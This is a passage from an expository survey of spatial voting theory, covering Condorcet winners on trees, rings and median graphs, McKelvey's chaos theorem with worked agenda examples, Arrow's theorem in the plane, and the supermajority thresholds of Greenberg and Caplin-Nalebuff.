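A voter chooses between two options by comparing θ times the difference in benefits with the difference in taxes. As θ rises, the preference between them can switch only once, so preferences are single-crossing and (4,2) is a Condorcet winner. Euclidean voters with the same three ideal points have no stable point. The voters at (1,1) and (9,3) both prefer (4.1,1.6) to (4,2). In the tax model, only the voter with θ = 1 prefers (4.1,1.6), because its lower tax makes up for its worse services only if θ is below about 1.73.

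At (4,2), the voter with θ = 1 wants to cut both services equally and the voter with θ = 3 wants to raise both equally. These directions are opposite, so the two voters' indifference curves through (4,2) have the same tangent, the line x + y = 6. Because preferences are convex, a rival above this line can attract only voters who want more, a rival below it only voters who want less, and a rival on it nobody.

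When voters have convex preferences and differ in only one number, the median type's ideal point is unbeaten if all the other types' indifference curves through it share one tangent, with higher types wanting to move to one side of the tangent and lower types to the other. With three voters this condition is also necessary, because the outer two could agree on a small move unless they wanted to move in exactly opposite directions. With more voters it is not necessary, because different pairs of voters can want to move in opposite directions along different lines, as in Plott's arrangement.

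For Euclidean voters the indifference curves are circles. Circles through the same point have a common tangent there only if their centres and the point are on one straight line, so the condition again requires the ideal points to lie on a straight line. When the ideal points are on the quarter circle, the tangents differ, which is why almost everyone could agree to leave the median.

### Options on a tree

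All the conditions above restrict the voters. One can also restrict the options and leave the voters more freedom. Sen and Pattanaik's conditions rule out all cycles, which is more than a group needs if it only wants a winner. In *Single-peaked orders on a tree* (1982), Gabrielle Demange looked for conditions that guarantee a winner even if cycles remain among the losing options.

A *tree* is a network in which exactly one path connects any two points, so it can branch but has no loops. A line is the simplest tree. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if each voter has a favourite option and likes the others less and less along every path that leads away from it. The options could be sites in a valley where the roads branch and never rejoin. Elkind and colleagues suggest the political example of a left-right spectrum that branches at its ends. Voters might agree on the order of the moderate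 parties but disagree on whether an environmental party is further left than a feminist one.

**Theorem (Demange).** If an odd number of voters have preferences that are single-peaked on a tree, there is a Condorcet winner.

A walk starts at any option and moves to a neighbouring option whenever that neighbour beats the current one. It can never go back over a link, because the two neighbours would have to beat each other, and it cannot return by another route, because a tree has no loops. So it must stop at some option c that beats all of its neighbours.

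Now take an option d farther away, and let x be the neighbour of c on the path to d. A majority prefers c to x. Once a voter's preferences start to fall along a path, they keep falling, so everyone in this majority likes d even less than x. The same majority therefore prefers c to d, and c is the Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, the same approach gives an unbeaten option.

Take a hub h with three branches that lead to the tips a, b and c. One voter favours each tip:

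- Voter 1 ranks the options a, h, b, c.
- Voter 2 ranks them b, h, c, a.
- Voter 3 ranks them c, h, a, b.

All three rankings are single-peaked on this tree. Every path between two tips passes through the hub, so a voter who favours a tip must rank the hub second but can order the other tips freely. These rankings have the form of Miller's example of a Condorcet winner that no voter ranks first, with the hub as the option everyone ranks second. The hub beats each tip by two to one, and the tips form a cycle.

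Without the hub on the ballot, no option wins. The guarantee for trees is therefore weaker than the one for single-crossing preferences, which still holds after any option is removed. Removing a tip, or an option with only two neighbours, preserves the guarantee because the remaining options still form a tree. Demange also showed that every tree except a line allows cycles, because any such tree has a junction with at least three branches.

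Trees permit many more rankings than lines do. On a tree with a hub and seven tips, any ranking that puts the hub first or second is single-peaked. That allows 10,080 rankings, compared with 128 for eight options on a line. A Condorcet winner is guaranteed when all voters' rankings are single-peaked on the same tree. Demange proved that if any other ranking is added to the full set for that tree, some group of voters has no Condorcet winner.

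Majority preference cannot cycle among the tips if voters rank options by distance along the branches. These preferences are intermediate, with each voter's location as the type, so the majority ranks all options as a voter at the median location would. Suppose the branches to a, b and c are 1, 2 and 5 kilometres long, and one voter lives at each tip. The median location is the hub, so the majority ranks a above b and b above c.

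This still holds if an option combines a location with a price. In one of Demange's examples from 2012, each voter's cost is the price of using a facility plus the distance to it. If the three voters above choose between a facility at a with a price of 3 and a free one at c, a voter at the hub would have a cost of 4 for the first and 5 for the second, and so would prefer the first. The majority also prefers it, with only the voter at c opposed.

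### Options on a ring

A stable outcome is no longer guaranteed when the options lie on a ring instead of a line, even if all voters rank options by distance. Suppose three people choose the time of a daily event, and their ideal times are midnight, 8:00 and 16:00. Noon beats midnight and every time between midnight and 4:00, because noon is four hours from the ideal times of the second and third voters, and the earlier times are more than four hours from both. A 4:00 event loses to one at 22:00, which is closer to the ideal times of the people who want midnight and 16:00. By symmetry, every time of day loses to some other.

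Placing the options on a ring does not restrict the possible results of majority voting if each voter's preferences only have to fall in both directions from a favourite until they meet at a least-liked option. Condorcet's three rankings fit on a ring of three options, and Elkind and colleagues report a proof by Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner that every possible pattern of majority wins and losses can arise on some ring.

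*Condorcet winners on median spaces* (Buechel 2014) shows that trees are the only networks that guarantee a winner for all single-peaked preferences. Every connected network that is not a tree contains a ring. Buechel takes the shortest ring and constructs three voters for whom one option on it beats everything except a single rival. That rival loses to a third option, so there is no winner.

### Street grids and median graphs

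A street grid contains many rings, but it always has a stable option if voters rank crossings by walking distance. Walking distance on a grid is city-block distance, so the coordinate-wise median is unbeaten. Voters A, B and C live at crossings, and their median, (1,1), lies on a shortest route between any two of them.

Networks in which every three points have exactly one such meeting point are *median graphs*. Trees are median graphs because the paths between any three points meet at one junction. Grids are too, but a ring of eight points is not. Hans-Jürgen Bandelt and Jean-Pierre Barthélemy proved in *Medians in median graphs* (1984) that if voters rank points by path length, a median graph that contains no three-dimensional cube has an unbeaten point, and that this point has the smallest total distance to the voters. So the theorem for city-block distance extends to less regular networks,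 such as a grid of streets with dead-end roads attached.

Closing one crossing can be enough to lose the guarantee. Take a grid of three by three crossings, with voters at (0,0), (2,1) and (1,2). With all crossings open, (1,1) is unbeaten. If a park replaces the centre and nobody can walk through it, the other eight crossings form a ring, and each of them loses to another by two to one:

| Crossing | Loses to | With the votes of |
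|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (2,2) | (2,1) and (1,2) |
| (1,0) | (2,2) | (2,1) and (1,2) |
| (2,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) and (1,2) |
| (2,1) | (0,2) | (0,0) and (1,2) |
| (2,2) | (2,1) | (0,0) and (2,1) |
| (1,2) | (2,0) | (0,0) and (2,1) |
| (0,2) | (1,0) | (0,0) and (2,1) |
| (0,1) | (2,2) | (2,1) and (1,2) |

The restriction on cubes is also necessary. A cube's eight corners represent the answers to three yes-or-no questions, and the distance between two corners is the number of answers that differ. Demange's counterexample is in effect Humphreys and Laver's five-voter example for three issues, except that the two voters who share an ideal point are at (0,0,0) instead of (−1,−1,−1). The other three voters again prefer (1,1,1) to (0,0,0), so (0,0,0) loses by three votes to two.

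### Single-peaked preferences on a grid

Path length treats all directions alike, but two voters with the same favourite crossing may disagree about whether going north is worse than going east. Single-peaked preferences on a network allow this disagreement. They require only that, for any option, a voter prefers every other point on a shortest path from their favourite to that option over the option itself. On a grid, this is the rectangle condition of Barberà and colleagues.

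Even the smallest grid, a square of four options, then has no guaranteed winner. Suppose a town can build a pool, a library, both or neither. In an example by Buechel, retold here with these projects, three voters rank the options as follows:

- Voter 1: neither, pool, library, both.
- Voter 2: pool, both, neither, library.
- Voter 3: library, both, neither, pool.

A majority opposes each project on its own, so the median is to build neither. But voters 2 and 3 prefer both projects to neither, so they can trade support and pass the package by two to one. The package loses to the pool alone and to the library alone, and each of those loses to building neither. If voters ranked options by path length from their favourite, voters 2 and 3 would be indifferent between both and neither, because each is one project away from their favourite, and the trade would fail.

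If voters 2 and 3 preferred neither to both, building neither would be a Condorcet winner. No other option could be one, because Buechel proved that only the median can be a Condorcet winner on any median graph with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences. Suppose x is not the median, and let y be the next point on a shortest path from x to the median. The link between x and y divides the network into the points closer to x and the points closer to y. The median is closer to y, and so are more than half of the voters' favourites. For each of these voters, y is on a shortest path from their favourite to x, so they prefer y, and y beats x.

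The result implies that if two candidates each want as many votes as possible and neither could gain votes by changing position, both must be at the median. Buechel shows that candidates who care about policy can end up away from the median when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose one candidate has voter 1's preferences and the other has voter 2's. If the first proposes neither project, the second can win by proposing both, which is the first candidate's worst outcome. In the only equilibrium, the first candidate proposes the pool alone, the second proposes both projects, and the pool wins.

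### Voter types on a median graph

Demange's 2012 paper puts the voters, instead of the options, on a median graph. Each point of the graph is a voter type. Preferences are intermediate, meaning that a type on a shortest path between two others agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, the majority ranking is the median type's ranking. The options can have any number of dimensions, and the graph may contain cubes.

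Majority voting can still have a stable outcome when voters' types form a cube. Suppose a type consists of three yes-or-no characteristics: whether a voter owns a home, is married and has a job. If preferences are intermediate on this cube, voters can disagree about a given pair of options only along one characteristic. If that characteristic is home ownership, all owners prefer one option and all renters prefer the other, whatever their marital status or employment. If most voters are owners, the owners' preferred option wins. Other pairs may be decided by other characteristics. The median type has the majority's answer on each characteristic, so it agrees with the majority about every pair, even if no actual voter is of that type. For example, if one voter is a married owner without a job, another is an unmarried owner with a job, and the third is a married renter with a job, the median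 type is a married owner with a job.

The condition is strict, because a married renter and an unmarried renter may not differ on any question that also divides owners from renters. But a set of rankings must have this structure if majority voting is to have no cycles whenever all voters choose their rankings from the set. Puppe and Slinko (2015) show in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* that such a set forms a median graph on which the rankings are intermediate. They assume that the set also contains every majority ranking that an odd number of these voters can produce, and observe that this loses no generality.

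## What happens without a stable point: the chaos theorems and an Arrow-type impossibility

Most groups of Euclidean voters have no unbeaten point. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that majority preference alone does not confine such a group to a few sensible compromises near the middle.

**Theorem (McKelvey).** If voters have Euclidean preferences and every point is beaten by some other point, then for any two points x and y there is a finite chain of options from x to y in which each option beats the one before.

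Another chain leads from y back to x, so any two points of the plane lie on a common cycle.

### An agenda that leaves everyone worse off

When three voters have ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy, so the theorem applies. Suppose the current policy is the coordinate-wise median of these points, (1,1), and someone puts three proposals to the vote in turn. The table gives each voter's distance from each option.

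| Option | A | B | C | Beats the one before with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.41 | 3.00 | 3.00 | |
| (3.9,3.9) | 5.52 | 2.90 | 2.90 | B and C |
| (5.2,−1.5) | 5.41 | 2.77 | 6.92 | A and B |
| (−5.2,1.1) | 5.32 | 9.20 | 6.84 | A and C |

In each vote, the two supporters get about 0.1 closer to what they want, and the third voter ends up at least 4 further away. Each voter loses one vote, so after three votes all three like the outcome less than the starting policy, (1,1). They would vote unanimously to return to it, which completes a cycle of four policies.

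Adding a fourth vote to the same agenda would take the group from (−5.2,1.1) to (−3,−3) with the votes of A and B, even though all three voters prefer (1,1) to (−3,−3).

An agenda setter would more likely aim for their own ideal point. Each voter's ideal point would lose a direct vote against (1,1) by two to one, but a voter who sets the agenda can reach it in two votes. B first proposes (3.9,3.9), which beats (1,1) with the votes of B and C, and then proposes (4,1), which A and B prefer to (3.9,3.9). C can start with the same proposal and then propose (1,4). A can first propose (−0.35,1.33), which A and C prefer to (1,1), and then (0,0), which A and B prefer to (−0.35,1.33).

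### Why repeated reflection moves the outcome outward

Each proposal is close to the mirror image of the current option in a median line. The mirror image of (1,1) in the line through B and C, x + y = 5, is (4,4). B and C are on this line, so they are equally far from (1,1) and (4,4). A proposal slightly short of the mirror image, such as (3.9,3.9), is closer to both of them than (1,1) is. The next proposal is close to the mirror image of (3.9,3.9) in the line through A and B, and the last is close to the mirror image of (5.2,−1.5) in the line through A and C.

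This works for any odd number of voters. Fewer than half of the ideal points lie strictly on the current option's side of a median line, so more than half lie on the line or beyond it. The voters with those ideal points all prefer a point just short of the current option's mirror image to the current option itself.

It remains to show that such votes can move the outcome as far as one likes. Two median lines that are not parallel meet at a point. That point is not a total median, so some third median line misses it. With an odd number of voters, each direction has only one median line, so the third line is not parallel to either of the others, and the three lines form a triangle. Let c and r be the centre and radius of the triangle's inscribed circle.

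Suppose the current option is on the same side of one of these lines as c, at distance s from it. Measured from c at a right angle to the line, the option is at r − s, and its mirror image is at r + s. Its position along the line does not change. By Pythagoras's theorem, the reflection therefore increases the squared distance from c by

(r + s)² − (r − s)² = 4rs.

There is always a line for which s is at least r. An option's distance from a line counts as positive if the option is on c's side and negative otherwise. If we multiply each of the three distances by the length of the corresponding side and add the results, we get twice the triangle's area, wherever the option is. Twice the area is also r times the perimeter, so the average of the three distances, weighted by side length, is r. At least one of the distances is therefore r or more.

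Each reflection in a suitably chosen line thus adds at least 4r² to the squared distance from c. Stopping just short of the mirror image reduces this gain by as little as we like, so the chain eventually leaves every bounded region. Once the chain is far enough out, every voter is closer to the target y than to the current option, so the last vote, for y, is unanimous.

The circle inscribed in triangle ABC has its centre at about (1.65, 1.65) and a radius of 1.20. The four options in the table are 0.92, 3.18, 4.75 and 6.87 away from that centre.

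A group with a total median has no cycles, but after a tiny shift in one ideal point its cycles cover the whole plane. The radius r also explains this abrupt change. If the median lines almost meet in a point, r is tiny, and each vote can move the outcome only slightly farther from the center. Miller therefore treats the symmetric case as the limit of the others.

The same argument applies to an even-numbered group with no unbeaten point. If more than half of the voters lie on or beyond a line, any point strictly on the near side of it is beaten. Helly's theorem, which concerns when convex sets share a point, implies that if such lines together rule out every point, three of them are enough to do so. The three long diagonals of the shifted hexagon, which enclosed a small triangle, are an example.

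### Other preferences, and moves without jumps

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the chaos result does not depend on Euclidean distance. Voters need only have continuous preferences, with no two voters' preferences coinciding over any small region. Virtually all points then usually belong to a single cycle, and exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions at the edge of the region the cycle covers. The result also covers weighted voting and other rules under which exactly one camp can win, however the voters split in two.

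City-block voters do not meet the second condition. Among options above 4 on the first issue and above 1 on the second, A and B both prefer a lower sum of the two positions, so their preferences coincide there. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the stable point that city-block distance guarantees.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns a different kind of instability, and Miller notes that writers often confuse it with McKelvey's. Here policy moves continuously, and at every moment some majority must favour the direction of movement. This rules out the jumps across median lines on which McKelvey's chains depend. If policy moved from (1,1) towards (4,4), B and C would support the movement as far as (2.5,2.5), which is on the line between their ideal points. Any further step would take policy away from both ideal points, so the movement would lose its majority.

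Continuous movement can circulate inside the triangle ABC forever, because every point inside it has small cycles around it, but it cannot go far outside. From any point outside the triangle, the direction to one voter's ideal point lies between the directions to the other two, and any small move that those two prefer is also preferred by the voter in the middle. Every majority for a small move therefore includes that voter, so policy must move closer to that voter's ideal point. By this argument, continuous movement that starts inside the triangle never gets more than about 0.6 outside it, whereas the agenda in the table ended more than 5 from A, the nearest corner.

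This protection disappears with a third issue. Suppose three voters decide three issues, and the current policy is not on the plane through their ideal points. The directions to the three ideal points are then linearly independent, so some small move produces any chosen combination of gains and losses. A small move can therefore help two voters slightly and hurt the third much more. After three such moves, one favoring each pair, all three voters are worse off, and the process can continue in small steps.

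Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, put forward general results of this kind for smooth preferences. He found that with an odd number of voters, cycles generally run through the whole space when there are three or more issues, and continuous majority movement can connect any two points when there are four or more. With an even number of voters, each threshold is one issue higher.

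### How many issues it takes to lose stability

McKelvey's theorem assumes that there is no unbeaten point. How often that happens depends on the number of issues and on whether the number of voters is odd or even.

| Issues | Odd number of voters (3 or more) | Even number of voters (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always a stable option, with single-peaked preferences | Always a stable option, with single-peaked preferences |
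| 2 | Almost never | Some groups are stable, but few large ones |
| 3 or more | Almost never | Almost never |

The table covers voters with smooth preferences, including Euclidean ones. "Almost never" means that a slight change in preferences destroys any stability. The in-between entry covers even-sized groups in the plane, where Tovey's bound shows how quickly stability becomes rare. Two voters are an exception, because a majority requires both of them and so any point between their ideal points is unbeaten.

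For Euclidean preferences, a group is a list of ideal points, and one can ask how likely a random list is to have a stable point. Preferences in general have no such natural probability distribution, so theorists asked instead whether stability survives slight changes in preferences. Rubinstein (1979), in *A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium*, proved that the societies with a majority-rule equilibrium form a nowhere dense set. This means that near any society there is another that has no equilibrium and whose close neighbours have none either.

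The strength of such a result depends on which preferences count as close. Rubinstein defines closeness by voters' rankings, and two rankings can be close overall even if the voters want to move in quite different directions from a particular point. Most of the later theorems use a stricter definition, which also requires the slopes of the utility functions to be close.

Schofield (1983) gave the thresholds in the table, two issues for an odd number of voters and three for an even number. In *Structural Instability of the Core*, McKelvey and Schofield extended the claim to rules that require q votes out of n. They claimed that stability almost always fails once there are 2q − n + 1 issues, or sometimes fewer. If the set of possible policies has an edge, their claim needs one more issue, because a policy at the edge can be stable when voters would like to move to policies outside the set.

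Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that these proofs were incorrect and that their method implied a much weaker result. As Greinecker (2009) states it in *Generic Core-Emptiness in Spatial Models of Voting*, Banks's condition guarantees instability under majority rule with 100 or 101 voters only when there are at least 52 issues. With three voters it requires at least three issues, although A, B and C have no stable point with two.

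Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, found the exact thresholds by a different and much longer argument. Schofield's claimed thresholds were correct for majority rule but wrong for some larger majorities. For example, when 30 of 35 voters must agree and there are 26 issues, McKelvey and Schofield's formula implies that stability almost always fails, but Saari showed that some groups have a stable point that survives slight changes in preferences.

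Saari also explains 2q − n intuitively, as the number of voters the losing side must win over to become the winning side. He suggests that a proposer needs roughly one issue to attract each of them. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, the losing side needs only one more voter, so two issues already exceed the limit. With an even number it needs two more, so the limit is two issues.

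Banks's correction does not affect McKelvey's 1976 theorem, since its proof needs only median lines.

### Arrow's theorem in the plane

If majority voting fails in the plane, one might look for another way of ranking policies. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 how little room there is when voters may rank options in any order. His conditions apply to a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a group ranking:

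- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If all voters prefer a to b, the group ranks a above b. This is the weak Pareto condition.
- How the group ranks a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a and b. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of his conditions. In a dictatorship, the group ranking always follows one voter's strict preferences.

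Black's theorem shows that Arrow's conditions do not imply a dictator on a line, where majority voting among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences satisfies them all without one. Euclidean preferences are also a severe restriction, but Border (1984) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Spatial Models* that Arrow's conditions again imply a dictator if the voters' ideal points can be anywhere in a space of two or more dimensions.

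Arrow's proof carries over because it needs only three options at a time. Call a set of voters *decisive* for a over b if the group ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in the set does. Suppose that a set S gets a ranked above b even when everyone else prefers b. Take a third option c that is not on the line through a and b. Let everyone in S rank the options in the order a, b, c, and let everyone else put b first and order a and c as they like. The group ranking puts a above b because of S, and b above c because all voters do. By transitivity, it puts a above c. By independence, this depends only on how voters rank a and c, and the voters outside S could rank those two in any order, so S is decisive for a over c.

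Repeating the step with other options shows that S is decisive for every pair. If the next option is on the same line as the other two, the proof can use an intermediate point off the line.

The set of all voters is decisive by the Pareto condition, so there is a smallest decisive set. Suppose it has more than one member and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank the options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and all other voters c, a, b, which are Condorcet's three rankings. Both parts rank b above c, and together they are decisive, so the group also ranks b above c. If the group ranks a above c, the first part has prevailed against everybody else, and by the previous step it is decisive. If not, the group ranks b above a by transitivity, so the second part has prevailed against everybody else and is decisive. Either case contradicts the assumption that the original set was the smallest.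 The smallest decisive set is therefore a single voter, the dictator.

All of this requires only that voters can have any of the six rankings of three options. In a plane, whenever the three options are not on one line, the perpendicular bisectors between them create six regions, one for each ranking. On a line, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, and a set of voters that is decisive over one pair of options need not be decisive over every pair. Ehlers and Storcken (2002), in *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments*, show that a set of voters that can impose a over b, where a is to the left of b, can also impose a over anything to the right of b. The same set need not be able to impose b over a.

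Ehlers and Storcken also describe the rules that avoid the impossibility on a line. Apart from how it treats ties, any such rule that treats all n voters alike is equivalent to majority voting among the n real voters and n − 1 imaginary ones whose preferences never change. With three real voters, two imaginary voters at opposite extremes cancel out, leaving ordinary majority voting. If both imaginary voters are at the far left, the leftmost real voter always decides.

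Border's proof relies on a space without limits. Real policies have limits, such as a budget, so the point where the three bisectors meet may be outside the set of possible policies, and then some of the six rankings do not occur. Ehlers and Storcken proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds if the possible policies form a closed, bounded and convex region that is not confined to a line, and ideal points can be anywhere in it.

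Any rule for the plane therefore violates at least one of the conditions. Majority voting violates transitivity. Another rule ranks options by their distance from the coordinate-wise median, and with an odd number of voters it satisfies every condition except independence. For A, B and C, it ranks (1,1) above (3,3). If C's ideal point moves from (1,4) to (3.5,3.5), the coordinate-wise median moves to (3.5,1), and the rule now ranks (3,3) above (1,1). C prefers (3,3) to (1,1) both before and after the move, so no voter's preference between the two options has changed.

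Border contrasts his result with the theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, under which any rule for choosing among three or more options that no voter can manipulate is dictatorial. That theorem does not hold for Euclidean preferences, because choosing the median on each issue is neither dictatorial nor open to manipulation. With the same preferences, however, no rule for ranking all policies meets Arrow's conditions.

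### What the chaos theorems do not show

McKelvey's theorem shows that certain chains of options exist, but not how likely a group is to follow one. To lead a group along such a chain, someone has to know every voter's preferences, choose all the proposals and decide when voting ends. For example, after B's two-vote agenda leads to (4,1), A and C would vote to return to (1,1), so B has to prevent that vote.

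B's agenda also works only if voters vote sincerely, comparing just the two options in front of them. C supports (3.9,3.9) for a gain of 0.1 but ends up with (4,1), which is more than 1.2 worse for C than the original policy. If C foresees this, C votes against (3.9,3.9), and B's agenda fails at the first step.

The proposals must also be available. If the two numbers in the running example were budgets, which cannot be negative, neither (5.2,−1.5) nor (−5.2,1.1) would be possible, although B's agenda would still work. On a fixed ballot there may be no cycle. If the ballot consists of the three ideal points and (1,1), (1,1) beats each of the others by two to one. Greinecker doubts that an agenda setter could in practice propose one competing amendment after another.

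Many readers nevertheless took the theorems to mean that majority rule produces chaos. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle complained of the "mischief" the theorems had caused and argued that a science of politics does not depend on equilibrium of this kind. Greinecker thinks that, since politics is not in total chaos, the results mainly show which models not to use. For instance, a model in which two parties choose positions and want only to win usually has no equilibrium in which each party sticks to one position, because any position loses to some other.

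McKelvey's own conclusion in 1979 was about a method rather than how committees behave. Theorists had hoped to narrow down the outcome by looking for a set of options that cycle among themselves and beat every option outside it. This method rules out no options if that set is the whole space.

### Tullock's objection

Nine years before McKelvey's theorem, Gordon Tullock argued in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967) that majority cycles exist with two issues but are of little practical importance. He assumed a large electorate spread evenly over the possible policies. Any line that splits such an electorate in half passes close to the centre, so an option closer to the centre almost always beats one farther out. Cycles then occur only among options very near the centre, which differ so little that nobody would bother to propose changing one for another.

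If there is no unbeaten point, McKelvey's cycles cover the whole plane, however many voters there are, so the claim that cycles stay near the centre is false as a statement about majority preference. Tullock was right about the geometry, though. If an odd number n of voters are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, there is no unbeaten point, but every median line passes within sin(90°/n) of the centre. That distance is 0.5 for three voters and 0.016 for 101. Chains of majority votes still lead from the centre to the edge, but with 101 voters they need at least 33 votes.

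Tullock gave an intuitive argument and left the proofs to others. In 1984, John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel made his argument precise with the yolk, which for evenly spaced voters is a circle with the radius just given. Feld, Grofman and Miller then showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that the smaller the yolk, the harder it is to control the outcome through the agenda, and that moving a group toward the centre is much easier than moving it away.

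Tullock's other point, that people ignore very small differences, has also held up. In the five-voter group where one voter moved by 0.01, a rule against changes smaller than 0.01 would make the origin stable, because no point farther away than that beats it. Feld and Grofman study norms of this kind in *Stability induced by no quibbling*. Tovey (2010), in *The instability of instability of centered distributions*, argues that slight, plausible changes to the model of voter behaviour are enough to overturn the instability theorems. As the title indicates, he is concerned with electorates balanced around a centre.

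The size of the gains voters must ignore for a central point to be stable depends on the electorate. With 101 voters around the circle, every option that beats the centre is within about 0.03 of it, so moving to one of them brings no voter more than about 0.03 closer to their ideal point. For A, B and C, the centre of the yolk is stable only if voters reject changes that bring them less than about 0.33 closer to their ideal points, which is 8% of the distance between A and B. A rule against small changes would not protect (1,1), because the options that beat it extend almost to (4,4).

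## How many votes a rival can win: larger majorities and small winning sets

When no point is stable, every option loses some majority vote, but some options lose more heavily than others. For Euclidean voters with ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), the option (−3,−3) loses to (1,1) unanimously, while (1,1) never loses by more than two to one. A group can therefore make some options stable by requiring more than a bare majority to change policy. The majority needed depends on the number of issues and the voters' ideal points.

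### Two thirds in the plane

A point's *worst share* is the largest share of voters that any rival can win against it. For A, B and C, every point of the triangle, including its sides and corners, has a worst share of two thirds. Every point outside has a worst share of 100%, because the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three voters. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, call the lowest worst share among all points the min-max rate. It is two thirds for these three voters, and no group of Euclidean voters in the plane has a higher rate.

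**Theorem.** For any number of Euclidean voters in the plane, some point has a worst share of at most two thirds.

For each set of more than two thirds of the voters, there is a smallest convex region containing its members' ideal points. Each set leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three sets have a voter in common, whose ideal point lies in all three regions. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite number of convex regions in the plane have a common point, all of them do. Some point x therefore lies in all the regions, and geometers call such a point a *centrepoint*.

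Let y be a rival to x. The voters who prefer y all lie strictly on y's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment from x to y, so the smallest convex region containing them also lies there and does not contain x. Since x is in the smallest convex region containing any set of more than two thirds of the voters, at most two thirds prefer y.

The example of voters A, B and C shows that no smaller share is enough. Replacing each of them with a thousand voters at the same place gives an electorate of 3,000 in which every point can still lose by two to one.

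A rule that requires more than two thirds of the votes also prevents cycles among Euclidean voters. Suppose y beats z under this rule. If the centrepoint x were on z's side of the bisector between them, or on the bisector itself, more than two thirds of the voters would be strictly on one side of a line through x. A small step towards them would then beat x, which is impossible for a centrepoint. So x is closer to y than to z. Every successful proposal therefore moves the outcome closer to x, and no chain of successful proposals can return to its start.

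The drawback of requiring a larger majority is that the outcome depends more on the starting point. For A, B and C, more than two thirds means all three voters, so every point of the triangle is stable. If the current policy is A's ideal point, it stays in place even though B and C both prefer (2,2).

### Greenberg's threshold

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved a much more general version. Suppose n voters decide m issues, the options fill a closed, bounded and convex region, and preferences are continuous and convex. Then every such electorate has a point that no rival beats with d or more votes if and only if d is greater than

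(m / (m + 1)) · n.

Greenberg's theorem guarantees every group a stable point if a rival needs a large enough majority to win. With one issue, a bare majority is enough, as in Black's theorem. With two issues, the majority must be more than two thirds, and with three issues more than three quarters. The theorem does not require Euclidean distance, so it also covers city-block voters who weigh the issues differently. Such voters may have no unbeaten point, but some point never loses by more than two to one. Saari's thresholds for larger majorities instead concern whether some group has a stable point that survives slight changes in preferences.

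Crès and Ünver describe Greenberg's worst case, which extends the triangle to more dimensions. With three issues, four voters have ideal points at the corners of a tetrahedron. Any point inside loses three to one to the nearest point on a face, because that nearest point is closer to all three corners of the face. With ten issues and eleven voters arranged the same way, every point inside loses to some rival ten votes to one.

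For a fixed ballot of T options and n voters who can hold any rankings, Greenberg found that d, the number of votes needed to defeat an option, must exceed ((T − 1)/T) · n to guarantee an undefeated option. A short counting argument shows that this is enough. Suppose every option lost to some other with at least d votes against it. Moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle of at most T options. Fewer than n/T voters oppose each step, so fewer than n voters oppose at least one step. Some voter therefore prefers each option in the cycle to the one before, which is impossible. Condorcet's three rankings show that the threshold is exact for three options, because each option loses with exactly two thirds of the voters against it.

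These thresholds rise towards unanimity as issues are added, yet Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and corporate charters seldom require more than 70%. They attribute this to parties bundling many issues into a few ideological dimensions. If candidates can only propose platforms on a line or plane within the full issue space, each voter's ideal point matters only through its projection onto that line or plane. Crès and Ünver take Greenberg's worst case, choose the line or plane at random, and let the number of issues grow. The average voter's position then almost surely becomes stable under a rule close to a bare majority. This makes the worst case look fragile, but the result depends on the random choice, and real parties may well bundle issues in the directions that divide voters most.

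### Electorates without clusters

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff looked for a guarantee of stability that does not weaken as issues are added. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), they showed that a 64% rule produces no cycles under certain restrictions on individual preferences and the distribution of voters. They extended this result in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) and called the extension a mean voter theorem, because the stable point is the average of the voters' ideal points.

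Suppose Euclidean voters are spread evenly over a convex region of the plane. Any line through the average ideal point then leaves at least 4/9 of them on each side, so the average never loses more than 5/9 of the votes, or 55.6%. To prove this, turn the region so that the line is vertical, and compare the region with a triangle in two steps:

1. Replace the part to the left of the line with a triangle of the same area that has the same height at the line and narrows to a point on the left. Because the region is convex, this can only move voters further left on average.
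2. Extend the triangle's two sides to the right of the line until that part also has its old area. The extended triangle is at least as tall as the region was at every distance from the line. The same area therefore fits closer to the line, and again voters can only move left on average.

The result is one large triangle whose average point is on the line or to its left. A vertical line through this triangle's average point cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the length and height, and so 4/9 of the area. The original line is on or to the right of this one, so at least 4/9 of the voters are to its left. The same argument works for the other side.

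If voters' ideal points are spread evenly over the triangle ABC, their average is (5/3, 5/3). A rival position a small step from this average directly towards any side wins almost 5/9 of the votes, so the bound of 5/9 cannot be lowered.

The bound for a *concave* density is slightly higher. A density is concave if its value at the midpoint between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. The region under its graph is convex and has m + 1 dimensions, so the bound for m issues with a concave density is the same as for m + 1 issues with an even spread. For example, suppose the density in a triangle rises steadily from zero at one corner to its highest value along the opposite side. A small step from the average voter position towards that side wins up to 37/64 of the votes (57.8%).

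The same argument, with a cone in place of the triangle, limits a rival's vote share to 1 − (m/(m+1))ᵐ when voters' ideal points are spread evenly over m issues. The table compares the guarantees.

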